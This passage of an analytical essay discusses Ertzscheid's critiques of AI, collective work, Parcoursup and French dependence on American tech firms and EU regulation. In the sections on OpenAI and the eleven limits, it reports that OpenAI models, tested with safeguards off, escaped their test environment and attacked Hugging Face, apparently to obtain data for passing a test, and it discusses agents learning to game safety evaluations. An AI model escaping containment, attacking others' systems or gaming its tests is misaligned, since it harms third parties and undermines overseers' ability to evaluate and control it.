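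Making AI has also created new groups. Venezuelan data workers set up online groups to find tasks and work out what clients wanted, and Casilli and colleagues quote an 18-year-old who founded one. The French workers in the same research were the most isolated. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers from several countries investigated their own workplaces with their colleagues. People seem to organise when they need each other badly enough, and an assistant that meets everyday needs may give them fewer occasions to do so.

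### Lévy's more hopeful circuit

The philosopher Pierre Lévy, who has written about collective intelligence since the 1990s, also starts from the fact that people teach AI systems together, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. In a talk in December 2025, he described a circuit in which people create information, the stored information trains models, and the models help people create more. On this view, Clara is still relying on other people when she asks a chatbot, because she is drawing on what thousands of accountants have written about refunds.

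Lévy calls this the optimistic version and spends much of the talk on how the circuit can go wrong. A pro-Russian network called Pravda publishes about 3.6 million articles a year on more than 150 websites, mainly to get them into training data. Lévy cites a study in which leading chatbots repeated or confirmed Pravda's material more than a third of the time, so he wants everyone to take responsibility for what they put online. That is reasonable advice, but people who write careful posts can't control whether a company gives them more weight than propaganda.

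Clara's thousands of accountants are also not a collective in Ertzscheid's sense, because they have never met and she can't argue with them or change their minds. Lévy is right that AI comes out of collective effort, but people can still use it alone. His circuit includes people, data and models, but leaves out the company that owns the model and the difference between the company's shareholders and Boris in his internet café. Alombert (2025) addresses ownership in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, asking whether people could produce AI collectively, outside the private companies that now run it.

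## Why does he think public institutions are exposed to AI companies, and who can check them?

A university or a ministry is also a collective in Ertzscheid's sense and can lose the same everyday exchanges as Clara's office, but it also has to answer to the public. Voters can replace the people in charge of a public service, but this achieves less if those people can't change the software, don't control the computers it runs on, or have to take the supplier's word for what it does. French public bodies depend on companies in all of these ways, though Ertzscheid's main example is a state-owned system.

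### Parcoursup, a platform no company owns

Ertzscheid has written about Parcoursup at least once a year since it opened in 2018. On 24 October, two days before the government was due to announce changes to the system, he went back over those posts. In *Abolir Parcoursup avant qu’elle ne devienne une plateforme purement disciplinaire*, Ertzscheid (2026) explains that three of his children have applied through it and that he assesses applications. For a little over two years he has also administered it for his institute of technology, a job he didn't ask for but took on because colleagues were off sick.

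His first post, in May 2018, described whole classes in which every pupil saw only "refused" or "waiting" on the screen, two weeks before the baccalauréat. A year later he blamed the government's refusal to let pupils rank their choices. Suppose Inès gets offers from five courses on the same morning. She can take only one, but until she decides, the other four places stay blocked and four other pupils keep waiting. If she had ranked her choices, the system could have given her the highest one available and released the rest at once. Unranked lists let Inès compare real offers before she commits, but they make other pupils wait longer.

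In June 2021, Ertzscheid calculated that 216,900 pupils had no offer. He subtracted the 506,100 who had one from the previous year's 723,000 successful baccalauréat candidates. This probably overstates how many were still waiting, because some school-leavers never apply, but the number is still large.

The ministry published the code of Parcoursup's national algorithm in May 2018. The code shows how the system sends out offers once each course has ranked its applicants, but not how the courses rank them, which is what most applicants would like to know. Ertzscheid tried to explain his own department's part in a May 2020 post titled "Je suis un algorithme local" (I am a local algorithm). He said that he and his colleagues still tried to read nearly every file. He also wrote that Parcoursup gets a generation used to being governed, and that people with political projects hidden behind algorithms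 do the governing, rather than the algorithms themselves.

Parcoursup shows that a government can hide a choice behind software as easily as a company can. Replacing American suppliers with French or public ones would therefore address only part of Ertzscheid's complaint. Because no AI company profits from Parcoursup, the example can't show that commercial AI harms universities.

### The tools civil servants use

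The best French evidence on commercial tools comes from the state's own purchases and bans. In March 2025 the education ministry awarded a contract for Microsoft products worth up to €152 million over four years. Staff have years of files in Microsoft's formats, and an office that leaves must still exchange documents with the offices that stay. This makes it hard for any office to leave first, even if all of them would be content to leave together.

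Chatbots are newer, and the state has found it easier to reject one. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reported that the government had barred officials from tools like ChatGPT to protect sensitive data and was imposing a French model instead. All state employees were to get several new tools from 16 June. David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, presented the plan in an interview headed with the line that attack is the best defence.

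The ban shows that a government can still refuse the best-known AI product while its staff are only beginning to rely on it. Staff may ignore the ban, since anyone can open ChatGPT on a phone. A French chatbot also doesn't address Ertzscheid's worry about collectives, because an official can consult it before a colleague just as easily.

### Other people's computers

Even a French model has to run on servers, and these may belong to an American company. US law allows American authorities to demand data from such a company even when the server is in Europe. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He answered under oath that he couldn't, and added that it had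 never happened.

The French state knowingly took this risk with the Health Data Hub, which gathers medical records for research. It put the hub on Microsoft's cloud from the start, and in 2025 was still looking for a way to move it.

Companies can also cut off a customer. In August 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, and he told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts. A government would have more means of resisting than one judge, but a ministry that keeps its email and files on an American cloud also has far more to lose.

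The National Assembly held its own inquiry into digital dependence in 2026. Dependence on infrastructure is thus well documented, and a company's sworn testimony is hard to dismiss as a critic's exaggeration. Ertzscheid writes less about this dependence than about ranking and language, and Rikap's account of the cloud is more useful on that subject.

### Taking OpenAI's word for it

A ministry that moved everything onto its own servers would still find it hard to know what a leading AI system can do, because the company that builds the system runs most of the tests and decides which results to publish.

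Ertzscheid used to discount alarming announcements about AI. In an essay AOC published on 20 July 2026, he treated claims that the most powerful models were a cyber Armageddon and a "terminator langagier" (a terminator of language) as part of the story people tell about AI. The next day, by his dating, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing them with their usual safeguards off. In his article on AI as *nécrotechnie*, posted on 6 September, Ertzscheid wrote that the theory that such announcements are storytelling for investors "ne tient plus" (no longer holds).

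Ertzscheid changed his mind about the danger, but he still doesn't trust the companies. He remarks that those who say they can still control these systems are often the ones who make them. He also cites a report on the French technology site Clubic that OpenAI took almost a week to notice the attack. If that is right, even an honest company can give an unreliable account of its systems, because it may not know what they are doing.

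Yet Ertzscheid relied on OpenAI to explain why the models acted as they did. He notes that the account comes from a press release, then repeats its explanation that the models were looking for data that would let them pass the test. That may be right, but the events would also fit agents trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test rather than steal the answers. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is correct without the company's records, so even an independent check would depend partly on the company.

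An agent that works out how its examiner gives marks would be at least as worrying as one that steals the answers to a single test, because it may be able to use that knowledge on many other tests, including those meant to check whether it is safe. With either motive, the attack looks more like Ertzscheid's own description of Facebook, where software does harm by pursuing a goal the company chose for it, than like the machine uprising of science fiction to which he compares it.

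### The eleven limits

*Nécrotechnie* combines the Greek words for "corpse" and "craft" or "technique". Ertzscheid started the article intending to build a model of eleven "limites informationnelles anthropologiques", human limits concerning information that he thinks we are now exceeding. He began with the attack on Hugging Face, then brought in other AI news from the summer.

He calls the limit that "we" crossed in July entropic, a term he takes from information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while the toss of a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. Ertzscheid, who says he is simplifying a great deal, treats entropy as a natural disorder that information stabilises and organises. Nobody has measured such a limit for a society, so he is using it as a metaphor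 for losing control, and the evidence for it is the attack.

### Did AI break public services?

The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer criticised other people, well before the attack, in a way that could also be applied to talk of a crossed limit. In February 2025, as the French government prepared to host a summit on AI, several French organisations signed a critical appeal called Hiatus. In *Faut-il critiquer l’IA ?*, Bortzmeyer (2025) said he generally agreed with them but thought their appeal gave AI too large a role.

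Hiatus argued that AI and austerity reinforce each other in public services. Bortzmeyer replied that governments had been breaking those services before AI, often in the name of putting them online. His example is ANEF, the website where foreigners apply for French residence permits. France's rights ombudsman found that it had caused serious and widespread breaches of people's rights. Bortzmeyer also pointed out that critics who treat AI as a complete break with the past agree on this point with its most enthusiastic promoters.

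Bortzmeyer sees "AI" as mainly a marketing term without a precise definition. Alombert is also wary of the term, because she sees it as part of a habit of crediting digital products with mental abilities, as in "smart phones" and "smart cities".

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Ertzscheid. He was criticising a public website four years before ChatGPT existed, and he blamed the people behind it, much as Bortzmeyer does with ANEF. The criticism applies more to his September article, which claims a break with the past. But the attack on Hugging Face also counts against Bortzmeyer's doubt that the new tools fundamentally change the old questions. In that attack, an AI system broke into another organisation's computers while its owner was testing it. ANEF can do serious harm by leaving someone without papers and perhaps without a job, but it doesn't do that. Bortzmeyer was writing in early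 2025, when AI systems could do much less on their own.

### Free software and an open index

Ertzscheid proposes remedies, even though the title of his September article ends with a joke that AI's toothpaste is out of the tube, and good luck putting it back. He wants the state to abolish Parcoursup, and his older calls for education, regulation and independent services don't require anyone to undo AI.

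Free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share, is the alternative closest to Ertzscheid's own practice, since Framasoft, a free-software association, hosts his blog. In November 2026 Framasoft (2026) gave itself three years to offer simple, smooth and robust tools, under the slogan of "rewilding" the internet. A week later it relaunched *Dégooglisons Internet* (2026), a website with alternatives and step-by-step guides for people who want to leave the big companies but don't know where to begin. Ertzscheid's use of Framasoft's servers doesn't commit him to all of these plans.

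Free software lets a university change suppliers without changing programs. If the firm that maintains its email system doubles the price, another firm can take over the same code. The university still needs staff who understand the system, and it loses some of the saving if it has to hire them. An AI model that anyone can download gives the university a similar freedom, but it also needs computers to run the model.

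Free code doesn't settle who makes the rules. When the ministry published Parcoursup's algorithm, pupils still couldn't see how courses ranked them. Framasoft seems aware of this problem, since its blog carries a motto to the effect that it would be a great missed opportunity if free software freed only code.

Ertzscheid's 2017 question about an independent way of reaching information raises the issue of the web index, the stored record of pages that a search engine consults to answer a query. Building one is expensive, so most small search engines rent results from a larger company. According to the European Commission, the OpenWebSearch.EU project aims to develop the core of an Open Web Index, which developers could use to build their own search engines under European data protection law.

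Such an index would suit his argument about ranking, because several services could rank the same pages differently and readers could choose among them. It wouldn't attract readers to those services, though, because most people would probably stay with the search engine that came with their phone. It also wouldn't bring visitors back to publishers by itself, since a company could write AI summaries from a public index as well as from its own.

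### What regulators can demand

In 2020 Ertzscheid thought the companies would keep avoiding regulation. The European Union has since designated ChatGPT under its Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has to assess the risks its service poses to society, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. The rules directly address the problem of relying on what companies say about themselves, although OpenAI still writes the risk assessment and chooses the auditor.

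The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission may therefore have little power over an experiment that goes wrong before a model's release.

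Dependence on tools and infrastructure makes these powers harder to use. A government will hesitate to restrict a model if doing so would immediately stop its hospitals and tax offices from working. France's ban on ChatGPT for officials matters more for reducing this dependence than for protecting data, because a state that already has another tool in place can credibly threaten a company.
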